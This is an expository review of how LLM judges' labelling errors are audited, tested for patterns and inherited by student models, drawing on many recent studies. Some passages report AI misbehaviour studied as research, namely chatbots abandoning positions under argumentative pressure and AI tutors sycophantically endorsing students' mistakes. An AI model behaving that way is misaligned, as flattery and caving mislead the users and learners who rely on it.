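Search models learn from queries paired with relevant and irrelevant documents. Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks*, used the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B to label documents as relevant, "hard negative" (plausible, but doesn't meet the need) or "easy negative" (clearly unrelated). Seven people labelled 150 query-document pairs, and the judge matched their most common label on 103 (68.7%).

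Of the 47 disagreements, 34 were about whether an irrelevant document was a hard or an easy negative. In 32 of those, the humans chose "hard" and the judge chose "easy". This pattern is strong but fairly harmless, because a student model trained only on relevant documents and hard negatives misses the useful examples that the judge mislabeled as easy but doesn't learn anything false from them.

The other 13 disagreements were about relevance itself. The judge called eight of the 30 relevant documents hard negatives and five hard negatives relevant. These errors are severe because training on them pushes the student to rank a relevant document below others, or an irrelevant one above them. They make up 28% of the disagreements and 8.7% of the pairs. Training keeps only the 87 pairs that the judge labelled relevant or hard negative, and 15% of those labels were wrong about relevance.

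In the sample, which has 50 pairs from each of three tasks, the agreement rate indicated little about how severe the disagreements were. The judge disagreed with humans most often on Text2SQL, a database task, but only one of the 18 disagreements was about relevance. It disagreed least often on MS MARCO, a set of web searches, where six of the 13 disagreements were about relevance.

The human labels had weaknesses too. Three of the seven annotators were study authors, and the other four were graduate students in the same research group. Agreement among the seven was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.606 on relevance.

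Au and Noronha (2026), in *Beyond Social Pressure*, tested whether chatbots abandon a position when a user attacks it with philosophical arguments. GPT-4o compared each chatbot's reply with its original position and scored it 0 if the chatbot held firm, 1 if it partly gave way and 2 if it gave way completely. Au and Noronha then compared the scores with one annotator's on 152 replies:

| | Judge: held firm | Judge: partly gave way | Judge: gave way completely |
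|---|---|---|---|
| Human: held firm | 37 | 20 | 2 |
| Human: partly gave way | 10 | 47 | 10 |
| Human: gave way completely | 2 | 14 | 10 |

The judge and the annotator agreed on 94 of the 152 replies (61.8%). Of the 58 disagreements, just four (2.6% of all replies) were between opposite ends of the scale, the only kind Au and Noronha call severe.

Their main results use a simpler measure, though: the share of replies in which the chatbot gave way at all. On that measure, a disagreement between 0 and 1 matters as much as one between 0 and 2. There were 34 such disagreements, or 22% of all replies. The judge scored 22 replies as giving way that the annotator scored as holding firm, and did the reverse with 12. The two kinds partly cancel out, so the share that gave way in this sample was 68% by the judge's scores and 61% by the annotator's.

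Some of these disagreements may not be errors. A second person labelled 30 of the replies and agreed with the first on 70% of them about whether the chatbot gave way, with a kappa of 0.395. On the same 30 replies, kappa between the judge and the humans was 0.405 to 0.469. Au and Noronha took this as a sign that the replies near the boundary are ambiguous. That is plausible, but 30 replies are too few to rule out a consistent bias in the judge, and two people who often disagree can't establish which of the 34 labels were wrong.

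In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the kind of error depended on the model. Ten models read 220 US Supreme Court opinions and answered 14 questions about the thinking behind each, such as whether the opinion follows the text of a law or its purpose. For that question, the models could pick either side or "Unknown/Hard to Say". Three law-trained annotators answered the same questions, and pairs of them agreed 69% of the time. The best models agreed with the annotators about as often.

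On average, the most common mismatch was a model choosing "Unknown/Hard to Say" when the annotator had taken a side. Zheng and colleagues suggest from this that most of the models' errors are mild, but the most common of three kinds of mismatch can be less than half of the total. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the most common mismatch was choosing the opposite side, so it must account for at least a third of their mismatches. If these models disagreed with the annotators on about 31% of labels, as the annotators did with each other, they took the opposite side on at least 10% of labels. Not all of those labels are errors, since the annotators also often took opposite views.

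Declining to answer can also be harmful, because a student model trained on the labels of a judge that often picks "Unknown" may learn to avoid taking a side.

A high rate of disagreement can also have little effect when the judge labels only a small part of the data. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a person relabelled 521 fields of AI-written citations and disagreed with the judge on 102. Two patterns in the judge's labels accounted for 66 of these. For example, the judge marked a mismatch when one identifier was for a paper's preprint and the other for its published version, while the person treated them as versions of the same work.

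Replacing the judge's labels with the human ones moved overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. This was almost guaranteed, because an exact comparison had already settled 94.1% of all fields and the human sample covered only 15% of the rest. Even if all 102 changes had gone the same way, overall accuracy would have moved by about 0.17 points. Relabelling every field that went to the judge could have moved it by up to about 1.2 points, if the judge and the person kept disagreeing at the same rate. It is more reassuring that the ranking of the models stayed the same when the researchers used only the fields that needed no judge.

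### Audits where the severe share was high

In other audits, most of the disagreements were real errors. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a human annotator who couldn't see the benchmark labels reviewed items on which a judge called JEV or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had disagreed with the label. JEV and GPT-6 disagreed with each other on 69 of the 350 items from JudgeBench, which asks a judge to choose the better of two answers. The annotator sided with GPT-6 on 57 of the 69 and with JEV on one. JEV was therefore wrong on 83% of these disagreements and on at least 16% of the 350 items. The review showed that the gap between the two judges was real and not, as the researchers had feared, a result of bad benchmark labels.

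When two judges disagree, almost all of the errors can also be in the same direction. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) used two judges to check whether AI tutors were sycophantic, for instance by going along with a student's mistake. The judges disagreed on 530 cases. The authors reviewed all of them and found sycophancy in 520 (98%), so the judge that had passed the reply was wrong in nearly every dispute. A model trained on the more lenient judge's labels would have learned that many of these replies were fine.

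The authors also reviewed 100 cases on which the judges had agreed, and overturned ten that both judges had passed.

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) inserted errors into 416 records of AI agents working with patient data and had six open-weight judges review them. When the judges saw only an agent's final answer, they couldn't detect errors that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct records. They did much better when they saw the clinical evidence, but MedGemma, a model built for medical use, still missed potentially dangerous medication overdoses that the general-purpose judges caught. Because Ghafouri planted the errors, the results show how well judges detect dangerous mistakes but not how often such mistakes occur in ordinary data.

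Humans may sometimes be the ones who missed the error. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a paper on false statements in medical text, reviewers examined 834 disputed sections, including 389 where the judge had flagged an error that the human annotators had missed or rejected. The reviewers found that most of the 834 sections contained an error. This doesn't prove that most of the judge's 389 flags were right, because the other 445 sections could account for the majority.

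When the task is to pick the better of two open-ended answers, it may not be possible to say who was wrong. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), pairs of human raters agreed on the overall winner in 246 of 396 comparisons (62%). They agreed on which answer had more of a particular attribute much more often, in 1,003 of 1,087 comparisons (92%). People seem to notice the same differences but give them different weight. The 62% figure is probably lower than usual, since the researchers had classed 21 of the 23 cases as disagreements. A judge that prefers the less popular answer in such a case may also just be weighting the differences differently. Its severe share could be close to zero or close to 40%, depending on whether that counts as an error.

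### Why the shares can't be pooled

| Labelling task | Sample | Agreement | What counts as severe | Severe share of disagreements | Severe share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correctness, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues | 3,212 labels, random | 97.5% | Judge misreadings and verbose answers | 39% | 0.97% |
| The same | The same | 97.5% | Those plus semantic closeness | 48% | 1.2% |
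| Document relevance, Lyu and colleagues | 150 pairs, 50 per task | 68.7% | Relevant and irrelevant confused | 28% | 8.7% |
| Giving way under pressure, Au and Noronha | 152 replies, stratified | 61.8% | Opposite ends of the scale | 7% | 2.6% |
| The same | The same | 61.8% | Holding firm confused with giving way | 59% | 22% |
| Legal philosophy, Zheng and colleagues | 220 opinions, 14 questions each | Close to the 69% between humans | Opposite side chosen | At least a third for three of ten models | About 10% or more for those three |
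| Better of two answers, *JEV-as-a-Judge* | 350 items | 80%, between two judges | Human sides with the other judge | 83% | 16% |
| Tutor sycophancy, *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* | 530 disputed cases | Not applicable | Judge passed a sycophantic reply | 98% | Not applicable |

A typical severe share calculated by averaging the last column would depend mostly on choices unrelated to how good the judges are. Combining the first three audits, with the narrower count for the first and the "opposite ends" definition for the third, gives 48 severe errors in 3,514 items, or 1.4%. Using the broader definition for the third audit raises the share to 2.2%. Both figures mostly reflect the audit of answer correctness, which supplies over 90% of the items.

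The studies also sampled differently. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues sampled at random. Au and Noronha sampled by model and by the judge's verdict, so their share needs reweighting before it applies to the whole benchmark. The tutoring study's 98% covers only disputed cases, which could be a small share of all replies.

The audits also compared the judges with different references: a single annotator's label in one audit, the most common label among seven people in another, and a human review of disputes between two judges in a third. A judge will usually look worse against one person than against a group, because that person's mistakes count against the judge.

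Even experts in one field may define a severe error differently. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) classes a disagreement between doctors as clinically significant if their conclusions would lead them to manage the patient differently. A misread date that didn't change the treatment wouldn't count under that rule, but it would in an audit that treated every wrong fact as severe. The severe share can also vary across the criteria of a single task. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five judges with clinicians in which even the best judge matched the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

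The severe share also depends on who grades severity. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a clinician graded 20 facts from medical notes as critical, supporting or peripheral, without seeing the grades that two language models had agreed on. The grades matched on 14 facts and never differed by more than one level, but the clinician agreed with only three of the models' seven critical grades. Among those seven facts, an audit using the models' grades would have counted more than twice as many critical errors as one using the clinician's.

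## Testing whether the judge's errors follow a pattern

A judge that makes few errors can still give a wrong result if the errors are all in the same direction. Suppose one judge mislabels 10% of a system's answers, wrongly accepting exactly as many as it wrongly rejects. The errors cancel out, and the measured accuracy is correct. Another judge mislabels only 2% of the answers, but always by accepting wrong ones, so it overstates accuracy by two percentage points.

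Errors that favour one system over another can also reverse a ranking. System A answers 70% of questions correctly and system B answers 65%, but B writes much longer answers. The judge rejects 3% of right answers from each system. It accepts 5% of A's wrong answers and 30% of B's, because it often misses mistakes in long answers.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 65% |
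| Right answers the judge accepts (share of all answers) | 67.9% | 63.1% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts (share of all answers) | 1.5% | 10.5% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 69.4% | 73.6% |
| Agreement with the true labels | 96.4% | 87.6% |

The judge puts B about four points ahead when A is actually five points ahead, and it agrees with humans 92% of the time on average. If it had accepted the same total number of wrong answers, but at an equal rate of 18.5% for each system, A would have scored 73.4% and B 69.5%. The agreement rate would still have been 92%, but the ranking would have been right.

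### Counting errors by group

The simplest test is to count false positives and false negatives separately for each group. Suppose the developer has human labels for 200 answers from each system:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 140 | 130 |
| Of these, the judge rejected | 4 (3%) | 4 (3%) |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 70 |
| Of these, the judge accepted | 3 (5%) | 21 (30%) |

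If the judge were equally likely to accept a wrong answer from either system, a split as uneven as 3 and 21 would occur in fewer than one audit in a thousand.

The percentages have to be calculated separately for right and wrong answers. The lopsided judge from earlier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of right ones on every topic. It will disagree with humans on 4.4% of answers in a topic where 30% of answers are wrong, and on 8.4% where 80% are wrong. Its overall error rate nearly doubles on the harder topic even though its errors are random.

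The judge's errors are worth comparing across groups, including those defined by difficulty and by the features recorded in the audit file, such as length and source model. Fang and colleagues advise stratifying the human-labelled sample by any groups the analysis will compare.

The table can also correct the measured scores:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

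For B this gives (73.55 − 30) / (97 − 30) = 65%, which is correct. But if the developer uses the pooled false positive rate of 18.5% for both systems, the corrected scores are 64.9% for A and 70.1% for B, which nearly swaps their true scores. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's true and false positive rates in the accuracy estimate, and one version of its method lets the rates differ between strata.

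Any such correction needs human labels. According to *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, when the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

### Regressing the errors on features

Tables become hard to interpret when the groups overlap. If B's answers are longer than A's, contain more lists and come mostly from one topic, separate tables for length, format and topic will all show a problem. A regression estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed.

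For each item, let e be the judge's label minus the human label, so that e is 1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 when they agree. The regression is

e = b₀ + b₁ × length + b₂ × format + … + b_k × difficulty

If the errors don't depend on the features, b₁ to b_k are all zero. A joint F-test checks this in one go. Let RSS₀ be the sum of squared residuals when the model contains only the average error b₀, RSS₁ the sum when it contains all k features, and n the number of items:

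F = [(RSS₀ − RSS₁) / k] / [RSS₁ / (n − k − 1)]

F is about 1 when the features explain no more than chance would, and larger when they explain more. Testing 20 features one at a time at the 5% level will produce about one false alarm even if there is no pattern. The joint test avoids this problem.

The developer should run the regression separately for right and wrong answers, for the same reason that the table needs separate denominators. Separate regressions also reveal features that raise both kinds of error. If long answers cause as many extra false positives as extra false negatives, the average of e doesn't change, so a single regression won't reveal the pattern.

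Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, applied an F-test to interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about parents' hopes for their eldest child. Sociologists marked which of 19 codes, such as "religious aspirations", applied to each answer in 789 of the interviews. ChatGPT and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 did the same. For comparison, the researchers trained small classifiers on the sociologists' labels.

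They then regressed each model's errors on the interviewee's characteristics, including refugee status, sex, education, income and history of trauma. The small classifiers' errors showed a pattern for one of the 19 codes, which is about what chance would produce at the 5% level. The language models' errors showed strong evidence of a pattern for many of the codes.

These patterns matter because regressing the judge's labels on refugee status gives the coefficient from the human labels plus the coefficient from regressing the errors on refugee status. Any link between the errors and refugee status therefore changes the result. With the sociologists' labels, refugees expressed low educational ambitions for their children significantly more often than hosts did. With ChatGPT's labels, the estimated difference had the opposite sign and was no longer significant. Parents also appeared more likely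 to have low ambitions for sons with ChatGPT's labels, but the sociologists' labels did not support this.

ChatGPT's labels were 90.9% accurate on average, against 96.9% for the small classifiers. The language models made about three times as many errors or more, which gave the F-test more power to detect a pattern. Some of the contrast between "one code" and "many codes" may therefore come from the number of errors rather than from how strongly they follow a pattern.

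The models in that study are now obsolete, but newer models also make patterned errors. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' labels with human labels for the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B chose "disapproval" 16 to 27 percentage points too often and "neutral" 12 to 14 points too rarely. Qwen3-8B chose "neutral" 16 points too often, so a pattern found in one judge may not hold for another.

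The researchers could partly predict which categories the models would label badly. They scored each of the 28 categories by how openly a comment's wording signals it, and this score correlated at 0.51 with how well the models matched people on that category. The models did well on gratitude, which people usually express in obvious words, and poorly on approval and realization, which a reader often has to infer. All four models were small and were given no examples. People also disagreed a lot about these comments, so some of the gap reflects real differences of opinion rather than errors.

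### Comparing the judge's preferences with people's

An error regression needs a clear right answer. When people rate replies from 1 to 5 or choose the one they like better, it makes more sense to ask whether the judge values the same things as they do. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, developed a statistical model called Bridge for this. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score for how much people like it, and that the judge's hidden score depends on the human one and on features of the answer:

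judge's score = β × human score + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

Here x₁ is length, x₂ and so on are other features, and β allows the judge to use a wider or narrower range of scores than people do. If γ₁ is zero, length has no effect on the judge's scores beyond its effect on people's scores. If γ₁ is negative, the judge gives length less weight than people do.

To fit the model, the researchers estimate the judge's probability of giving each possible rating, either from the judge's output probabilities or by asking it 50 times. They convert these probabilities into a hidden score, then use an ordinal logistic regression (a regression for ordered ratings) to predict the human ratings from that score and the features. Each γ has a standard error, so they can test it like any regression coefficient.

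They applied Bridge to six judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-8B, on two datasets. One contains 2,780 answers that people rated on a five-point scale. The other contains 5,000 pairs of chatbot replies from Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two replies. They began with 47 features, merged those that were closely related, and corrected the p-values for the number of tests.

All six judges gave less weight to length than people did, on both datasets. In Chatbot Arena, they also underrated creative and engaging replies and overrated bold text. The length result can be consistent with the usual finding that judges favour long answers, if people favour them even more. In that case, penalising length would move the judges' scores further from people's.

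It's less clear whether the judge or the humans are right. These human ratings are preferences, not verified labels, and users may be too impressed by long replies. The gap is an error by the judge if a developer wants to predict what people will choose, but the judge may be closer to the truth if the developer wants correct answers.

The researchers also tested the method on a judge with a known bias by telling GPT-4o-mini to mark down any answer that contained headers. The estimated bias was −1.0 for headers, with a standard error of 0.7, but −3.1 for lists. Without the instruction, the estimates were −0.4 and −0.2. The model may have started marking down lists as well, or the regression may have misattributed the header effect to lists, since the two often appear together. A developer who finds a bias against lists should therefore suspect related formatting too.

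### Questions the judge can't answer itself

When a judge works without a reference answer, its errors cluster on the questions it can't answer. For *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues had finance professionals write 160 difficult questions with reference answers, and added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing benchmark. Experts marked 1,200 answers from six models as right or wrong. Five of those models then acted as judges.

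One task was to pick the right answer from a pair containing one right and one wrong answer. When GPT-4o wrote its own reference answer first, its kappa with the experts fell from 0.86 to 0.16 on the questions it couldn't answer. The pairing rules out the artefact that lowers kappa when nearly all labels are the same. A judge that gets a question wrong will tend to accept the same wrong answer from others and reject the right one.

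A correct reference recovers much of the loss. The researchers compared several kinds of reference on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly:

| Reference the judge received | Kappa where the judge could answer | Kappa where it couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o's answer, checked by people | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Written by people | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Written by people, with a deliberate error | 0.22 | 0.24 |

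GPT-4o's checked answers helped almost as much as human-written ones, so much of the benefit comes from having a correct reference, whoever wrote it. But the checking matters, because when Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the GPT-4-written references for their 40 MT-Bench questions, they found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

Even when the judge had a human reference, kappa was lower on the questions it couldn't answer, so not knowing the answer can't be the only difficulty. For example, the correct reasoning may be long and hard to compare with the reference.

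*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic rewards, reports similar evidence from a judge that checked solutions without references. The judge rejected 49.0% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A developer can look for this pattern with little extra work by having the judge answer every question in the audit sample, without seeing anyone else's answer, and then counting its grading errors separately for the questions it answered correctly and those it answered incorrectly. The judge in the study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had a reference for every question, so this pattern was probably weaker there than it would be in an audit of a judge grading without references.

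### Why a second judge is a weak check

A second LLM judge is a cheap way to check the first, but the two often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 study in which nine leading judges were worth only about two independent votes. The usual formula for the number of independent votes that n judges are worth is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If nine judges are worth two independent votes, ρ is about 0.44.

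When two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.44, comparing their labels misses many of the errors, because both judges give the same wrong label. Suppose each judge mislabels 5% of items. If their errors were independent, the second judge would repeat 5% of the first one's errors. With that correlation, it repeats about 47% of them.

LLM judges also often disagree with each other. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five models from the GPT-4o and Qwen families label chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. The replies came from the drugs and weapons section of BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the replies, including pairs from the same family.

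Two judges can disagree often and still share most of their errors. Suppose each mislabels 20% of the replies, and the correlation between their errors is 0.44. They will disagree on 18% of the replies and both be wrong on another 11%. A developer who reviews only the disagreements will miss that 11%, which is more than half of each judge's errors.

Some of the conflicts on BeaverTails may arise because two models separate safe from unsafe differently, rather than because either made an error, since the dataset doesn't come with detailed labelling guidelines.

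Cases where judges disagree are still a good place to look for errors, as the disputes over AI tutors showed, but people also need to check the cases where judges agree. Choosing a second judge from a different developer helps, since judges may favour text from related models, but the nine-judge result suggests that the two judges' errors still won't be independent.

### When "no pattern found" is informative

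An audit may find no pattern because none exists or because it contains too few errors to reveal one. If 1% of items have severe errors, an audit of 3,000 items, about the size of the one by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, would contain only about 30 such errors.

Suppose half of the items are long answers and half are short. If length makes no difference, about 15 of the 30 errors will fall on each side. At the usual 5% significance level, the developer can only claim a pattern if at least 21 fall on one side. The chance of that depends on how much worse the judge really is on long answers:

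| Severe error rate on long answers, compared with short ones | Chance that 30 errors reveal it | Errors needed for an 80% chance | Items to audit at a 1% severe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as high | 18% | About 200 | 20,000 |
| Twice as high | 43% | About 70 | 7,000 |
| Three times as high | 80% | About 30 | 3,000 |

An audit with 30 severe errors will probably detect a threefold difference in error rates but miss a twofold one. Detection is even less likely when the suspect group is small. If long answers make up only a tenth of the sample and the judge errs twice as often on them, the chance of detecting this with 30 errors is about 30%.

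Testing several features makes a pattern even harder to detect. With five features, a standard correction requires a p-value below 1% for each, so at least 23 of the 30 errors must fall on one side. The chance of detecting a twofold difference then drops from 43% to 17%. A common rule of thumb for logistic regression is at least ten errors per feature, which allows about three features for 30 errors.

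Maia Polo and colleagues measured how quickly this kind of test weakens with less data. They reran Bridge on random parts of their data and counted how many of the gaps found in the full dataset were still significant. With half of the data, they recovered 60% of the gaps on the rated answers and 46% on Chatbot Arena. With a tenth of the data, or roughly 280 ratings and 500 comparisons, they recovered only 14% and 8%. They also found no significant gaps on technical questions in Chatbot Arena, but warned that this subset was small.

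A confidence interval describes a null result better than "no pattern found" does. Even if the 30 errors split evenly between long and short answers, the 95% interval for the share on long answers runs from 31% to 69%. The judge could therefore be making severe errors more than twice as often on long answers as on short ones, or less than half as often. If 1% of its labels are severe errors, the two error rates would still be within about 0.7 percentage points of each other. A gap that size may not matter when comparing systems whose scores are ten points apart, but it could when they are half a point apart.

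The developer can learn more from a small audit by choosing two or three features in advance and sampling extra items from the group under suspicion. Including the mild errors also helps if they probably have the same cause as the severe ones.

Another option is to edit the answers, which requires no new human labels. The developer takes 200 answers that people have already labelled, adds a few true but unnecessary sentences to each, and has the judge label them again. The additions don't change the correct label, so random variation between runs should change about as many verdicts from "reject" to "accept" as from "accept" to "reject". If 12 change to "accept" and only 2 to "reject", the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance is about 1.3%, which is good evidence that the judge favours longer answers.

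The edits need checking. Oesterling and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite unsafe replies to remove whatever made them unsafe, then tested whether the labels changed. Most of the rewrites they describe made sensible changes, such as swapping a dangerous item for a harmless one, but some only added a note that the content was fictional.

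## Training a student on fixed labels

A student trained on a fixed set of labels learns some of the judge's errors, while others average out.

### Two judges that are both right 90% of the time

Suppose two judges label the same yes/no task, and each gives the true label 90% of the time. The first flips a random 10% of the true labels. The second is wrong on every input of one kind, which makes up 10% of the data, and right on all the others.

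Suppose the inputs come in ten equally common kinds, and a simple student answers each kind with the label it saw most often for that kind in training.

| Training labels per kind of input | Student's accuracy, random errors | Student's accuracy, systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 90% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 90% |
| 25 | Over 99.9% | 90% |

The first student ends up more accurate than its judge, while the second never exceeds 90% accuracy because every training label for one kind of input is wrong. The copied-error rate, which is the share of the judge's wrong answers that the student repeats, falls to almost zero for the first student and is 100% for the second.

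Training a neural network has a similar effect, although the network doesn't sort its inputs into ten kinds. Training pushes the student towards the judge's label frequencies, so the first student learns that the judge labels inputs like this one "yes" about 90% of the time, and answers "yes".

Random errors do make the data less informative. Suppose the student has to choose between the right rule and a wrong rule that gives different answers on a share d of the inputs. With clean labels, the wrong rule makes d more mistakes than the right one. If the judge flips a share e of the labels, the right rule disagrees with e of them and the wrong rule with e + d(1 − 2e), so the gap between the rules shrinks to d(1 − 2e). Chance variation in that gap falls with the square root of the number of labels, so

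effective sample = (1 − 2e)² × actual sample

With e = 0.1, the factor (1 − 2e)² is 0.64, so 10,000 noisy labels are about as useful as 6,400 clean ones. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proved an early version of this result in 1988, for a learner that picks the rule that disagrees least often with its noisy examples. The number of examples their guarantee requires grows with 1/(1 − 2e)².

The 64% figure applies to tasks where even clean labels vary between similar inputs. In a task as clear-cut as the one in the table, one clean label is enough to determine the answer for similar inputs, so flipped labels do more harm. By a standard bound, 10,000 noisy labels are then about as useful as 4,000 clean ones. The student still learns the right answer, but it needs more labels to do so.

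### When random errors do lasting harm

The factor (1 − 2e)² reaches zero when e is 50%. Above 50%, most of the labels are wrong, and more data only makes the student more confident in the wrong answer. A judge with a high overall agreement rate can still mislabel most examples of a rare class.

Suppose 5% of messages contain a threat. The judge misses a random 60% of the threats and never flags a harmless message, so it agrees with the true labels 97% of the time. But a student trained on these labels will learn to call threats harmless, because most of them are labeled that way.

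This kind of error is easier to fix than a systematic one. The student has learned to give threats a 40% chance of being flagged and harmless messages a chance close to zero, so the developer can fix the error by flagging every message the student scores above 20%. The developer needs some human labels to find the right cut-off. Changing the cut-off would not help if the judge had labelled every threat in a particular dialect as harmless.

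A smaller gap between the two error rates matters much less. The earlier judge that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of right ones would lead its student to accept answers with at least a 45% chance of being right, instead of at least 50%.

People made systematic labelling errors long before anyone used LLM judges. CoNLL is a set of news stories in which annotators marked the names of people, places and organisations. *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* (Jain, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) describes how the annotators tended to label the city in a football club's name as a place, and how models trained on CoNLL make the same mistake with "Manchester United".

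They also use an influence function to trace such a mistake to its source. The function estimates how much the model's loss on one prediction would change if a particular training label were removed. As a test, the researchers planted an artificial token just before a person's name in some training examples. The trained model then labelled every word after that token as a person. For all of these predictions, the most influential training label was next to a planted token. An older version of the method, which traces errors to whole training examples instead of single words, found a planted example only 26.3% of the time.

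### What weak judges did to a small student

The preprint *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (Lu and Smith, 2025) measures how much worse a student performs when it learns from synthetic labels. Lu and Smith trained RoBERTa, a small encoder, once on gold labels, the reference labels that come with each dataset, and once each on labels from the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5. Each Qwen judge saw three examples in its prompt. The four tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative (IMDB), sorting products into four categories, classifying sentences from party manifestos as about the past, present or future, and separating hate speech from merely offensive tweets.

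An anonymous version of *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* reports limits of 5,000 training texts and 2,000 test texts per task. Lu and Smith trained every student five times. The table gives average accuracy, with macro-F1 in brackets. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are right) and recall (the share of true cases the model finds). Macro-F1 averages F1 over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

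| Task | Gold labels | 3B labels | 7B labels | Same prediction in all five runs, gold | Same, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8 (93.8) | 93.3 (93.3) | 93.0 (92.9) | 90.0% | 86.6% |
| Products | 96.3 (96.2) | 66.1 (66.6) | 92.7 (92.9) | 95.2% | 69.4% |
| Manifestos | 83.6 (79.4) | 66.0 (41.9) | 71.5 (60.6) | 82.0% | 30.5% |
| Toxic tweets | 91.1 (75.2) | 86.9 (65.2) | 83.9 (56.5) | 88.5% | 77.5% |

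Training on the synthetic labels barely lowered accuracy on film reviews but lowered it by 12 points on manifestos. Macro-F1 fell further than accuracy on the two unbalanced tasks, by about 19 points on each with the 7B labels. Lu and Smith read through the errors and found that both the judge and the student did badly on the rare classes, which suggests that the student copied the judge's mistakes there.

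With 7B labels, only 30.5% of the manifesto sentences got the same prediction in all five runs, although average accuracy varied by just 1.3 points. Two developers who followed the same recipe would have reported similar accuracy but gotten different predictions for a large share of the sentences. On toxic tweets, the student trained on the larger 7B judge's labels did worse than the one trained on the 3B judge's labels. However, the 7B student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across runs, so the order might not hold up.

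Some entries in the results look like mistakes. For example, with 3B labels on manifestos, the reported standard deviation of accuracy is 0.00, yet half of the predictions changed between runs. Five students with such different predictions are very unlikely to have exactly the same accuracy.

Lu and Smith also found that students trained on synthetic labels stopped improving earlier as the training set grew. Their own training sets had at most 5,000 texts, so part of their evidence is a chart from a 2024 study by Csanády and colleagues.

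### Checking the explanation for the plateau

To explain the plateau, Lu and Smith split the student's error in two. Let P be the true label probabilities for a text, P_S the judge's and P̂ the student's. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match. Averaging over possible training sets:

average KL(P ‖ P̂) ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + average KL(P_S ‖ P̂)

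The first term is the distance from the truth to the judge, and the second is the distance from the judge to the student. More synthetic labels can reduce only the second.

The preprint credits this to a 1998 paper by Tom Heskes, but his formula uses an average student in place of the judge's probabilities. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) gives the two terms as the distance from the truth to the average student and the average distance from the average student to the individual ones. The average student is the geometric mean of the predictions of students trained on different samples, rescaled to add up to one. *Bias-variance decompositions* (2025) gives the same average for this divergence. Lu and Smith's version follows only if the average student reproduces the judge's probabilities, so the preprint's "approximately equal" sign is more accurate than the "equals"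 sign in the anonymous version.

Even as an approximation, the formula doesn't separate random errors from systematic ones. Suppose the right label for a text is certain and the judge gives it 90% of the time. The first term is then −ln 0.9, or 0.11, however much data there is. But a student that learned those probabilities exactly would still answer correctly every time by choosing the most likely label. The formula limits how well the student's probabilities can match the truth. Accuracy plateaus only if the judge makes errors like those of the second judge or usually mislabels some class.

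### Filtering and ensembles

Lu and Smith tried two repairs on the 7B labels, both of which replaced suspect labels with human gold labels. The first replaced the most uncertain 5% or 25%, measured by entropy, which is higher when the judge spreads its probability more evenly over the options. The second, a consistency ensemble, had the judge label each text several times with different examples in the prompt and replaced any label that changed.

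| Task | 7B labels | After entropy filtering | After the ensemble | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.0 | 93.3 | 93.5 | 93.8 |
| Products | 92.7 | 91.8 | 95.1 | 96.3 |
| Manifestos | 71.5 | 71.1 | 81.6 | 83.6 |
| Toxic tweets | 83.9 | 81.6 | 89.2 | 91.1 |

According to the preprint's introduction, both methods recover 60–75% of the gap to gold labels. That is about right for the ensemble, which closed 57% to 84% of the accuracy gap depending on the task. Filtering lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks, although the drops were small compared with the variation between runs. The introduction also describes neither method as making training more stable, but the ensemble did so on three tasks. On manifestos, it raised the share of unchanged predictions from 30.5% to 81.5%, almost the same as with gold labels.

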